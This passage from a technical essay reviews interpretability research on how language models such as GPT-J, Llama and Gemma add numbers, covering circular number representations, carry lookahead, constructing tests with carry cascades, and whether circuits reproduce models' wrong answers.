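$$\max\Big(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} - 0.9\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Someone who drew its grid would label it a remainder rule. With a period of 100, a peak at 95 and a threshold of 0.95, the neuron is active for sums from 90 to 100, which looks like a range rule. A network that added purely by rotations on circles would therefore look like a set of range and remainder rules to anyone who examined one neuron at a time. Components that each follow a trivial rule can still carry out an algorithm together, as the gates in a pocket calculator's adding circuit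 do.

Not every rule comes from the four circles of the helix. A neuron that used only the circle with period 100 to respond to results between 150 and 180 would also respond to those between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. To respond to only one of these ranges, it must also use the straight line or a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers only up to 99, so their formula didn't have to account for this, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000. A rule for two identical numbers depends on their difference, so it can't come from a circle for the sum.

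GPT-J is the obvious model in which to compare the accounts directly. The labels and the formulas describe the same thing if neurons labelled as remainder rules have formulas dominated by periods 2, 5 and 10, and neurons labelled as range rules have formulas dominated by the long period and the linear term. Neurons that fit a rule but that no formula fits well would be the ones the circle account does not explain.

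*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites both studies as evidence that large models represent numbers on several circles at once. It also warns that a single label can suggest one self-contained mechanism when there are several interacting ones. This warning applies equally to "the Clock" and "a bag of heuristics".

### The step that combines the angles

The weakest part of the Clock account is step 3, in which the MLPs combine the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity

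$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles, but they could not isolate this computation in GPT-J. The identity requires products, and GPT-J's neurons only add up their inputs and then apply a fixed curve. A curved function can yield products, since $(u+v)^2$ contains $2uv$, but it also yields terms that other neurons must cancel. Researchers have found more than one way of combining angles in small transformers. So finding circles before and after this step doesn't tell us which way a large model uses, and the authors allow that the Clock may be one method among several.

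They also found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and suspected that its gated MLPs were the reason. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two values from the running vector, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other, so it can form products directly.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this model in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found much of the missing step. They gave it plain sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February, rather than turning a circle with twelve positions.

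They showed this by patching states both ways between sums and month questions, within small sets of directions found by distributed alignment search. When they patched the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched the state from six months after August into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14. This second patch never produced a month, and it produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. To explain the extra 100, the researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it reasons about months. One would also expect this error from circles whose periods all divide 100.

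For months, weekdays and hours, the MLP in layer 18 (counting from 0) combines the two inputs. The researchers found 28 neurons in that layer, about 0.2% of the total, whose output vectors point substantially into the directions that hold the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

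This count of 28 neurons is consistent with the 200 per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed, because Feucht and colleagues left the MLPs in all the other layers intact, whereas the earlier test removed many neurons from half of the network.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 that responds to 06:00 also responds to 16:00, and it writes to the circle with period 10. Each neuron always writes in the same direction, but how strongly it writes depends on the numbers. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of each group's neurons add up to an arrow that points close to 22 on that group's circle.

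In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one of the two multiplied values depends on one input and the other value on the other input. One neuron with period 5 has a value that responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. On its own, this is as good an example of a heuristic as any. But suppose that each value is a cosine of its input's angle, with offsets $\varphi$ and $\psi$. Their product is

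$$\cos(\alpha-\varphi)\cos(\beta-\psi) = \tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta-\varphi-\psi) + \tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta-\varphi+\psi)$$

The first term depends on the angle of the sum and the second on the angle of the difference. A few such neurons with different offsets can cancel each other's second terms, leaving the rotation that the Clock needs. Feucht and colleagues don't claim that the neurons follow this formula exactly, and the curve in the gate makes it an approximation at best. The formula still shows how neurons that each follow a simple rule could together add angles.

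The evidence is less clear for plain sums than for months and days. For the calendar and clock questions, the researchers could change either input separately just before the layer-18 MLP, with 93 to 99% success. For plain sums, the success rate was only about 62 to 64%, probably because earlier layers had already begun to combine the numbers. None of the 28 neurons keeps the two inputs separate in plain sums.

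Weekdays are even less consistent. In one experiment Monday behaves like 5, but in another, treating Saturday as 0 gives the best results. The researchers acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### How much of the answer the circles carry

If the circles hold the sum, moving the model's state around them should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues tried this in layer 18. They trained probes to find the circles using only plain sums. Then, while the model answered a question about months, weekdays or hours, they used the probes to set the positions on all relevant circles to a new number. The answers changed as predicted, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size.

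*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by Goodfire, where several of the authors work, presents the steering as proof that these circles are real computational objects. A footnote calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the unnatural strength, which is a better summary. Steering that has to be ten times too strong shows that later layers can read the circles, but not that they rely on the circles alone at normal strength.

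Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provide further evidence that something is missing. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of their month questions with sums up to 96. They then trained a small set of added weights only to move the two inputs closer to their ideal positions on the circles in layer 18, without using the right answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training on answers. This would be surprising if the model's method didn't involve the circles.

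But copying only the improved circles into the original model left accuracy practically unchanged, at 37.3%. The researchers recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. So training towards the circles also changed something else that mattered more for accuracy.

It may have changed how the model turns a sum into a month. Among month questions that the original model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could recover the correct sum in 63% of their patches. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model computed 30 but did not convert it to June. Cleaner circles for the inputs would not fix this kind of error.

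*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* claims that the shared circuit supports trust in the model on new kinds of addition, as long as the circuit is in use and controls the output. The same figures show that the circuit was often in use and correct while the output was wrong.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search in two models to find the directions that control the answer to a sum, then ranked these directions by how closely they align with the Fourier features. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 best-aligned directions out of 16 recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model from Google, the 11 best-aligned out of 22 recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%. The full effect required all 22. When the researchers set the circles directly to a chosen number, that number became the top prediction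 in 52% of cases in Llama and in about 5%, no better than chance, in Gemma.

The 84% for Llama came from swapping 11 directions. These align better with the circles than the other five do, but on average only 13.1% of their squared length lies in the Fourier directions. Most of what the researchers swapped was therefore something other than the circles, so the 52% from direct steering is more relevant.

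Probes find periodic structure in Gemma too, so finding circles in a model's activations does not show that the model adds by rotating them. Tokenization may explain part of the difference between Gemma and Llama. Gemma writes its answer digit by digit, and Juan and colleagues found that it stores the rest of the number in directions that barely affect the digit it is about to write. Changing the number in those directions redirected the next digit in 77.6% of cases. Llama does not have to store a two-digit answer this way.

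### Where the helix falls short

The helix does less well on other tasks, even in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their patching test on five of them. The numbers show how much each replacement for the vector of $a$ raised the correct answer's logit at its best layer:

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine generic directions | Powers of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
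| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$, for even $a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix does better than the generic fit on addition, subtraction and remainders, and worse on the other three tasks. On division by 5 it does no better than the polynomial, which has no circles. Describing GPT-J's numbers as helices is therefore detailed enough to predict how editing the vector for $a$ affects $a + b$, but not how it affects $a \times 1.5$. The model must hold information about $a$ that the formula leaves out.

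For two of the tasks, more circles could supply the missing information. The numbers 2 and 12 sit at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but multiplying them by 1.5 gives 3 and 18, which end in different digits. As $a$ increases, the last digit of $a \times 1.5$ repeats every 20, and the last digit of $a$ divided by 5 repeats every 50. The helix has neither period, but Feucht and colleagues found both in Llama3.1-8B. Adding them to GPT-J's formula would be an easy test. The extra circles wouldn't explain the small loss on $x - a = 0$, where the model only has to repeat $a$.

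These results also help explain why the two groups chose different names. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on addition, where the circles work best. Nikankin and colleagues wanted one description for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. A collection of rules may well be the better description of how these models multiply, even if they add mostly with circles.

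### Predictions that could separate the accounts

To show that a model adds by turning circles, rather than by rules that merely look periodic, one needs an experiment for which the two descriptions predict different results. The score formula suggests one. Suppose a researcher keeps the prompt "36 + 59 =" but turns one number's position on the circle with period 10 forward by one step. If the model adds angles with equal weight on each circle, the answer should stay at 95, because the circles with periods 2 and 5 still match 95, which scores 3.81 against 1.31 for 96. If the researcher turns all three circles forward by one step, the answer should become 96. The same should happen with any other pair of numbers. If the model instead uses separate rules, there is no reason to expect the same shift for every pair, since some pairs might lack a suitable neuron.

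The steering in Llama3.1-8B comes closest to this test. But it moved the circles for the finished sum rather than for one of the inputs, and at ten times their natural size, so it tests how the model uses a sum it has already computed more than how it adds.

Removing one period is less informative. The score table predicts that without period 2, the wrong-parity neighbours 94 and 96 should gain probability relative to 95. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2 during month questions, probability did move to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. But treating the two neurons as separate rules for odd and even results leads to the same prediction. The neurons' activity slightly favours the rules. One neuron is active for an even and an odd number, and the other only for two even numbers. Neither is active for two odd numbers, although a clean rotation would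 treat them like two even numbers because both sums are even.

The 29-point drop in the experiment by Nikankin and colleagues also doesn't show whether the model uses rotations on circles or many simple rules. Even if it uses circles, each neuron contributes more to some sums than to others, so removing the neurons for one remainder should mostly damage the sums with that remainder. A better test would be to remove a whole circle and check whether this damages all sums equally.

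Testing on new numbers could also separate the accounts, if the researcher chooses the numbers well. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL could add pairs of numbers that were not in its fine-tuning data, which rules out a table of memorised pairs but not a set of rules about ranges and remainders. A harder test would start with GPT-2-small and number embeddings already trained on text, as Zhou and colleagues did, then train the network only on sums in which neither number ends in 9. Because the embeddings already place 59 on the circles, a network that learns to add angles should still be able to answer 36 + 59, but one that learns a separate rule for each last digit would have no rule for 9. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a network might learn the rotation one digit at a time and complete it only after training on every digit.

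## Predicting accuracy on long sums: carries and rare cases

A typical coarse claim about addition is that "the model adds digit by digit and handles carries." At least two more detailed accounts fit this claim. In a full carry procedure, a carry can start at the units and travel as far left as the digits require. With a one-digit lookahead, the model works out each digit of the answer using only the pair of digits in that position and the pair just to the right.

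Both accounts give the right answer to 147 + 293. The first digit of 440 depends on whether the tens produce a carry, which they do regardless of the units because 4 + 9 = 13. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to exactly 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. They do, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the answer is 402. This is a carry cascade, a carry that passes through one or more digit pairs summing to 9. A model that uses only the tens can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Models that write their answers digit by digit from the left, as Gemma does, have to resolve the whole cascade before they write anything.

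### How often the accounts disagree

The figures in this subsection are a new calculation, not a published result. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less, 10 add up to 9, and 45 add up to 10 or more. The carry out of a pair depends on lower digits only when the pair adds up to 9, which happens in 10% of cases with random digits.

Suppose a model with a one-digit lookahead adds every pair correctly but assumes that a pair summing to 9 produces no carry. It makes a mistake whenever a carry does arrive at such a pair. Going through the sum from right to left, let $v_0$ be the chance that the model has made no mistake so far and the true carry is 0, and let $v_1$ be the same with a true carry of 1. Each further pair changes these to

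$$v_0' = 0.55\,v_0 + 0.45\,v_1 \qquad v_1' = 0.45\,v_0 + 0.45\,v_1$$

starting from $v_0 = 1$ and $v_1 = 0$, because nothing carries into the units. If the true carry is 0, pairs summing to 9 or less (55%) leave it at 0 and the rest turn it into 1. If it is 1, only 90% of pairs appear in the formulas. The missing 10% are the pairs summing to 9, where the model goes wrong. After $n$ pairs, $v_0 + v_1$ is the share of $n$-digit sums that the model gets entirely right.

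The table also includes a model that looks two digits ahead and fails only when a carry passes through two or more pairs in a row.

| Digits in each number | One-digit lookahead | Two-digit lookahead | Full carry procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 | 40% | 92% | 100% |

The coarse account is detailed enough to predict accuracy on two-digit sums to within five percentage points, but for 20-digit sums it is compatible with any accuracy from 40% to 100%.

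The model's rule for uncertain cases hardly affects its overall accuracy. If it chose between carry and no carry with equal probability, instead of always assuming no carry, its accuracy on 5-digit sums would fall from 83% to 81%. But it would fail on different sums. A model that assumes no carry fails on every cascade but never adds a carry that isn't there, while one that chooses at random misses some carries and wrongly adds others.

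### Separate neurons for separate digits

Good evidence supports the first half of the claim, that models add digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the pair of digits at one position. For example, a neuron for the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, because both have 7 + 1 in the units.

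To test the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the researchers ran prompts such as 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced these neurons' values with those from a different sum, such as 261 + 512 = 773. If the neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The model switched to the predicted answer in 51% of cases. The same test produced the predicted answer in 33% of cases for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. Together, the three groups make up about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer examined.

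These experiments used only sums without carries, on which a full carry procedure and a one-digit lookahead always agree. The researchers also copied the units neurons' values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into the model's run on 347 + 231. The answer could then become 572, with only the last digit changed, or 582, with the carry included. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. So this model seems to handle carries in a way that studying the digit neurons doesn't show.

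### Does the lookahead stop after one digit?

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose an exact rule for that route. Suppose a model adds several numbers and is about to write one digit of the answer. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could come into that column. According to the rule, the model considers two possible carries,

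$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and picks one at random. With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1 and the options differ only if $t = 9$.

The researchers first trained linear probes on Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, which also writes numbers digit by digit. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the answer's tens digit fairly well but its units digit less than 24% of the time. This is only weak evidence for the rule, because a model can handle a cascade without knowing the units digit if it knows whether the units produce a carry, and the probes didn't test for that.

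A more direct test used groups of 100 three-digit sums with different carry patterns. The models wrote the first digit correctly in these shares of cases:

| Tens pair | Carry from the units? | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 or more | No | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
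| Exactly 9 | Yes | 68% | 77% | 94% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 75% | 71% | 80% | 100% |

The Gemma models and Mistral make most of their errors where the rule predicts them, but they make fewer than it predicts. A model that did not use the units would choose the higher digit about equally often in the last two groups. That choice is right in one group and wrong in the other, so the model's accuracies in the two groups would add up to about 100%. The three models' accuracies add up to 143%, 148% and 174%, far more than chance could explain with 100 sums per group, so all three must use some information from the units.

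Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to write the carry in uncertain cases. That would explain the 94%, but it would also put accuracy on the last group well below 50%, whereas the model scored 80%.

Overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. The researchers predict that a model following their rule would get the first digit right in 97.4% of cases, and Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%. But their prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a pair sums to 9 in 10% of cases, so the rule would be right only 95% of the time. Always choosing the likelier carry would raise this to about 96%, still below Gemma-2-9B's accuracy. A better description is that these models handle direct carries reliably and carries through a pair summing to 9 unreliably.

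### Adding more than two numbers

The rule also predicts that accuracy falls as the model adds more numbers at once, because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so the rule gives only a guess whenever the column's own sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the expected first-digit accuracy is 87.8% for four numbers, 71.9% for seven and 55.5% for ten.

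With random digits, the last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. For $k$ numbers, up to ten, the rule then has to guess in $k - 1$ cases out of 10 and is wrong half the time, so its accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

or 85% for four numbers and 55% for ten. The correction is small, and the measured accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models stayed close to the predicted curve, falling clearly below it only with eight or more numbers.

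However, most of the predicted decline comes from the coin toss, not from the short lookahead. When four random numbers are added, some carries into the tens are much more common than others. If the tens digits add up to a number ending in 9, the units produce a carry large enough to change the hundreds digit in 93% of cases. If that sum ends in 7, the units must carry 3, which happens in only 2% of cases. A model that looked one digit ahead and always chose the likelier option would get the hundreds digit right about 95% of the time. A short lookahead alone therefore doesn't explain the measured decline. The models may guess at random, or they may get worse at adding longer columns.

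### Where one token ends and the next begins

Llama-3-8B answered every cascade in the table correctly. It writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to compute all three digits at once. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested the Llama models on six-digit sums, which they answer in two three-digit tokens. The model has to write the first token before it computes the second, and a carry can cross from the second into the first.

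In Llama-3-70B, accuracy on the digit just left of the token boundary was 79% without carries, 67% with a direct carry across the boundary and 48% when the carry first had to pass through a pair summing to 9. The smaller Llama-3-8B showed the same drop. The researchers conclude that all the models they tested look one digit ahead, whatever their tokenization. For Llama this can only apply across a token boundary, since the model handles cascading carries within a token almost perfectly. The researchers didn't test six-digit sums with a pair summing to 9 at the boundary and no carry, so we can't tell from the 48% whether the model guesses or usually leaves out the carry.

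The two studies from this group also found that the two models transmit the carry differently. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers replaced the values of the tens neurons in four layers with values from a sum whose tens produce a carry. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. The tens neurons therefore transmit the carry in Gemma, although they mostly didn't in Llama 3 8B. This is probably because Gemma writes the hundreds digit on its own, so the tens matter only for their carry at that step, whereas Llama also uses them to produce a digit of the answer.

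### Attention heads that fetch the carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the attention heads that deliver carries in Mistral-7B. They described each sum by the length of its carry chain, which includes the digit pair that produces the carry. The chain has length 1 in 44 + 28 and length 4 in 35556 + 24447, where the carry from 6 + 7 passes through three pairs that sum to 9.

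The researchers took two sums that differ in whether the chain ends in a carry and patched what single heads read at the deciding digit. For chains of length 1, one head in layer 20 raised the probability of the higher first digit by 52 percentage points. For length 2, no head changed it by more than about 2 points. The important heads attend to the next pair on the right, and their attention shifts one pair each time the model writes a digit. When the researchers blocked the attention of the top two heads to that pair, accuracy on direct carries fell from 99% to 35%, mostly because the model wrote the digit without the carry. Blocking random heads in the same layer reduced accuracy only to 97%.

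This is a mechanism for looking one digit ahead, and it fits the way accuracy falls on longer chains:

| Chain length | Mistral-7B, with carry | Mistral-7B, no carry | Gemma-7B, with carry | Gemma-7B, no carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 30% | 80% | 81% | 37% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 18% | 23% | 25% | 27% |

At length 4, the two accuracies add up to only 110% for one model and 118% for the other, so neither does much better than a model without access to the deciding pair. Mistral usually leaves out the carry, while Gemma usually adds one.

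Wang and colleagues then tried to correct Mistral's carries during the calculation. For each digit, a program worked out whether there should be a carry. If not, they blocked the heads' attention to the next pair, and if so, they increased the attention to the pair that produces the carry. Accuracy on random 20-digit sums rose from 2% to 38%. This confirms that the heads control whether the model adds a carry. It doesn't show that the model could have found the right carries by itself, because the program supplied them.

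The result also reveals how much the lookahead leaves unexplained. A model with a one-digit lookahead and no other faults would get 40% of 20-digit sums right, and Mistral gets 2%. When Wang and colleagues sorted the errors, they found that missing carries were the most common kind in short sums. In long sums, most errors came from misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns. This also helps explain why correcting the carries didn't bring accuracy anywhere near 100%. (That 38% is so close to 40% is a coincidence.)

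Training can change the mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on a mixture in which 60% of the sums had carry chains, half of them with a real carry. When they trained on chains of up to 10 pairs, the model solved 92% of the longest ones. Two new kinds of head appeared. The researchers suspect the first determines whether a pair sums to more than 9. The second attends directly to the digit that decides the carry, even if it is several places away. Ablating the first kind reduced accuracy on chains of length 4 from almost 100% to 55% but didn't reduce it on chains of length 1 and 2. The fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than those in training. The description "adds digit by digit and handles carries" fits the model both before and after fine-tuning, so it can't be used to predict which chains the model solves.

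### Small models trained only to add

Researchers have described the carry mechanism more completely in small models. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on five-digit sums. For most digits of the answer, each head looks at a different pair of input digits. One head finds the last digit of its pair's sum, which has ten possible values. Another finds whether the next pair to the right carries, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third finds whether the pair after that carries. The MLP then only has to map 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to the correct digit, though the researchers did not test this step experimentally.

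By this account, the model uses digits up to two places ahead, so it should solve 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one pair of digits, but fail on 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. The model's average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the right digits, was very low (0.009) and did not reveal the problem.

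The later paper *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer model. This matches the 99% calculated above for a two-digit lookahead and rules out the 83% for one digit. However, the paper gives 0901 as the model's answer to 555 + 446, which is what a one-digit lookahead would produce. A two-digit lookahead would give 0001, and the correct answer is 1001.

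Adding a second layer reduced the one-layer model's loss, but more training on cascades and more attention heads did not. Quirke and colleagues obtained models that carry over any distance by using two or three layers and training data in which 60% of the examples contained rare cases. They trained 46 models to add, subtract or do both, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and tested each on a million questions. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes, an accuracy above 99.999%.

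The researchers worked out from these models how a network can process cascades from left to right. The network labels each digit pair 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. The units pair is never uncertain. To combine the labels of two neighbouring pairs, the network keeps the left label if it is 0 or 1 and takes the right label if the left one is U.

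For 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and combining that with the third gives 1, so the answer starts with 1, which matches the correct sum, 1003.

An automated search found these steps in all 27 accurate models that add, including those that also subtract. Different models use different heads for the steps, so knowing the rule for combining labels would help predict how another model handles cascades, but a list of one model's heads would not. In four models, the researchers also swapped only the information about the deciding carry, and this changed exactly the answer digits that depend on it. They did not establish that any single head selects the deciding digit, and they do not claim that large language models work this way. The results for Mistral and Gemma suggest that those models, at least, do not.

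### Building a test that contains the rare cases

The sum 55555 + 44445 = 100000 is about as hard as five-digit addition gets. The units carry, and the carry has to pass through four pairs summing to 9. If a model works out each digit from the question alone, its answer reveals how far it looks ahead:

- one digit, assuming no carry when uncertain: 99,900
- two digits: 99,000
- a full carry procedure: 100,000

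A random test set will probably not contain such a sum. The chance that the units carry and the other four pairs all sum to 9 is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000, so a test of 1,000 random sums has about a 4% chance of including at least one. For longer numbers, even a very large test would contain few of these sums. A million random six-digit sums would include only four or five, so a model could get every one wrong and still make fewer than ten mistakes.

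A tester therefore has to construct the cases, and can do so systematically for short numbers. Each pair of digits sums to 8 or less, to exactly 9, or to 10 or more, and for the units only the presence of a carry matters. This makes $2 \times 3^{n-1}$ patterns for $n$-digit numbers, or 18 for three digits and 162 for five. Testing 20 sums for each of the 162 patterns would take 3,240 sums. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) uses a coarser division into five groups for three-digit sums and 13 for four-digit sums. For long numbers, varying the length and position of the cascade is more practical. The tester can pick the first number at random and then choose some digits of the second so that those pairs sum to 9.

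A group of questions that is too broad can hide the cases where the model fails. Quirke and Barez report a final loss below 0.001 for questions that involve a pair of digits summing to 9, which is lower than the loss for questions without any carry. But this group mixes many easy cases like 45 + 55 with the cascades on which the model fails. Quirke and Barez warn that such figures are not very informative. They also wrote more than 100 test questions by hand, labeling simple cases such as 25 + 79 separately from cascades such as 81818 + 18182.

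Each cascade also needs a counterpart without the carry. For 55555 + 44445, this could be 55555 + 44444 = 99999. Based on Wang and colleagues' results for chains of length 4, Gemma-7B would score 51 points above Mistral-7B on a test with only real carries, but 43 points below it on a test with only the counterparts. Neither test alone would show that both models are mostly guessing.

The first digit affected by the cascade is the one to check most closely, because later digits can adapt to an earlier mistake. Baeumel and colleagues found that when models wrongly start the answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, they tend to end up with 391. If they worked out each later digit separately, they would get 301.

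Accuracy on such a test will be lower than on random sums because the test contains far more hard cases. A tester can estimate accuracy on random sums by weighting each group's accuracy by how often the group occurs. In random three-digit sums, the tens digits sum to 9 and receive a carry in 4.5% of cases, and sum to 9 without a carry in 5.5%. With these weights, the group results for Gemma-2-9B give a predicted first-digit accuracy of 98.4%, close to the measured 98.8%. For Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives 97.4%, but the measured accuracy was 94.0%. This gap suggests that the model also fails on something the groups don't capture, which a tester should look for among the ordinary sums the model gets wrong.

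Even a well-built test, unlike a proof, cannot rule out every failure. If a model solves all 100 cascades of one kind, its true failure rate on that kind could still be about 3%.

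## Explaining a model's particular wrong answers

Llama3.1-8B correctly answers 98% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A program that always adds correctly therefore gives the same answer as the model 98% of the time, but it can't explain any of the model's roughly 200 mistakes. A circuit can also match most of the model's answers without explaining its mistakes, and the usual way of finding circuits makes this likely.

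Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni & Tegmark patched only prompts that the models answer correctly. A component that pushes the model towards 85 on some sums whose answer is 95 contributes nothing to the correct answers, so patching those prompts gives no reason to include it.

Including the model's wrong answers when testing a circuit doesn't help much if the score is an average over all answers. If a model gets 5% of its sums wrong, a circuit that reproduces all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones still agrees with it 95% of the time.

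### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts a model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong. For a prompt with the correct answer $y$, let $\hat y_M$ be the model's answer and $\hat y_C$ the circuit's. Then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

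The second quantity, the error agreement, requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. If the model answers 36 + 59 with 85, a circuit that answers 95, the correct sum, does not agree, and neither does one that answers 94.

Their most detailed results come from a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, not from arithmetic. The text "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" should continue with Sara. Choosing between the two names, the model picked the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 such prompts. The researchers tested a published circuit that other researchers had built by hand and circuits from three automatic search methods. With mean ablation, the results were:

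| Circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, 26 attention heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Because errors are rare in this task, the hand-built circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of all prompts even though it fails to reproduce 85% of the model's errors. Faithfulness compares the average gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's logit in the circuit with the same gap in the model. A score of 1.486 means that the gap is larger in the circuit. Ablation has removed some of what pushes the model towards the wrong name, so the circuit explains the model less well even though it does the task better.

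The objective of all three automatic methods was to match the model's whole output distribution, whether or not the model was right, so a preference for right answers can't be the cause. Part of the cause is that errors are rare, since the model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because the model answers more than 99% of these prompts correctly, the reweighted circuit matches the model less often overall.

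The rarity of wrong answers does not fully explain why circuits match them less often than right ones. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the examples used in the circuit search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

The gap between how well a circuit matches a model's errors and how well it matches its right answers also depends on the task and the ablation. On a task about Python documentation, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of a small model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. The hand-built name circuit matched more errors (40.6%) but fewer right answers (91.2%) when the researchers replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages.

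### Are errors just close calls?

A defender of these circuits could reply that when a model makes a mistake, its top answers often have nearly equal logits. If the logit for 85 is only 0.1 higher than the logit for 95, a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Low error agreement would then not be evidence that the circuit leaves out anything important.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with right answers that had the same gap between the model's top two candidates, to within 0.1 logits. The reply held up well for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder of two sets of science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it matched. On the easier set, however, circuits of three sizes in Gemma-2 2B still matched errors less often than the paired right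 answers, by 15 to 21 percentage points.

In the name-completion task, every circuit still matched the model's close right answers more often than its errors. The hand-built circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the errors. If it were merely unreliable on close calls, it would match about half of the errors, because there are only two names to choose from. Instead, it usually gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one, so it must be missing something that causes the errors.

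### Restoring what the circuit left out

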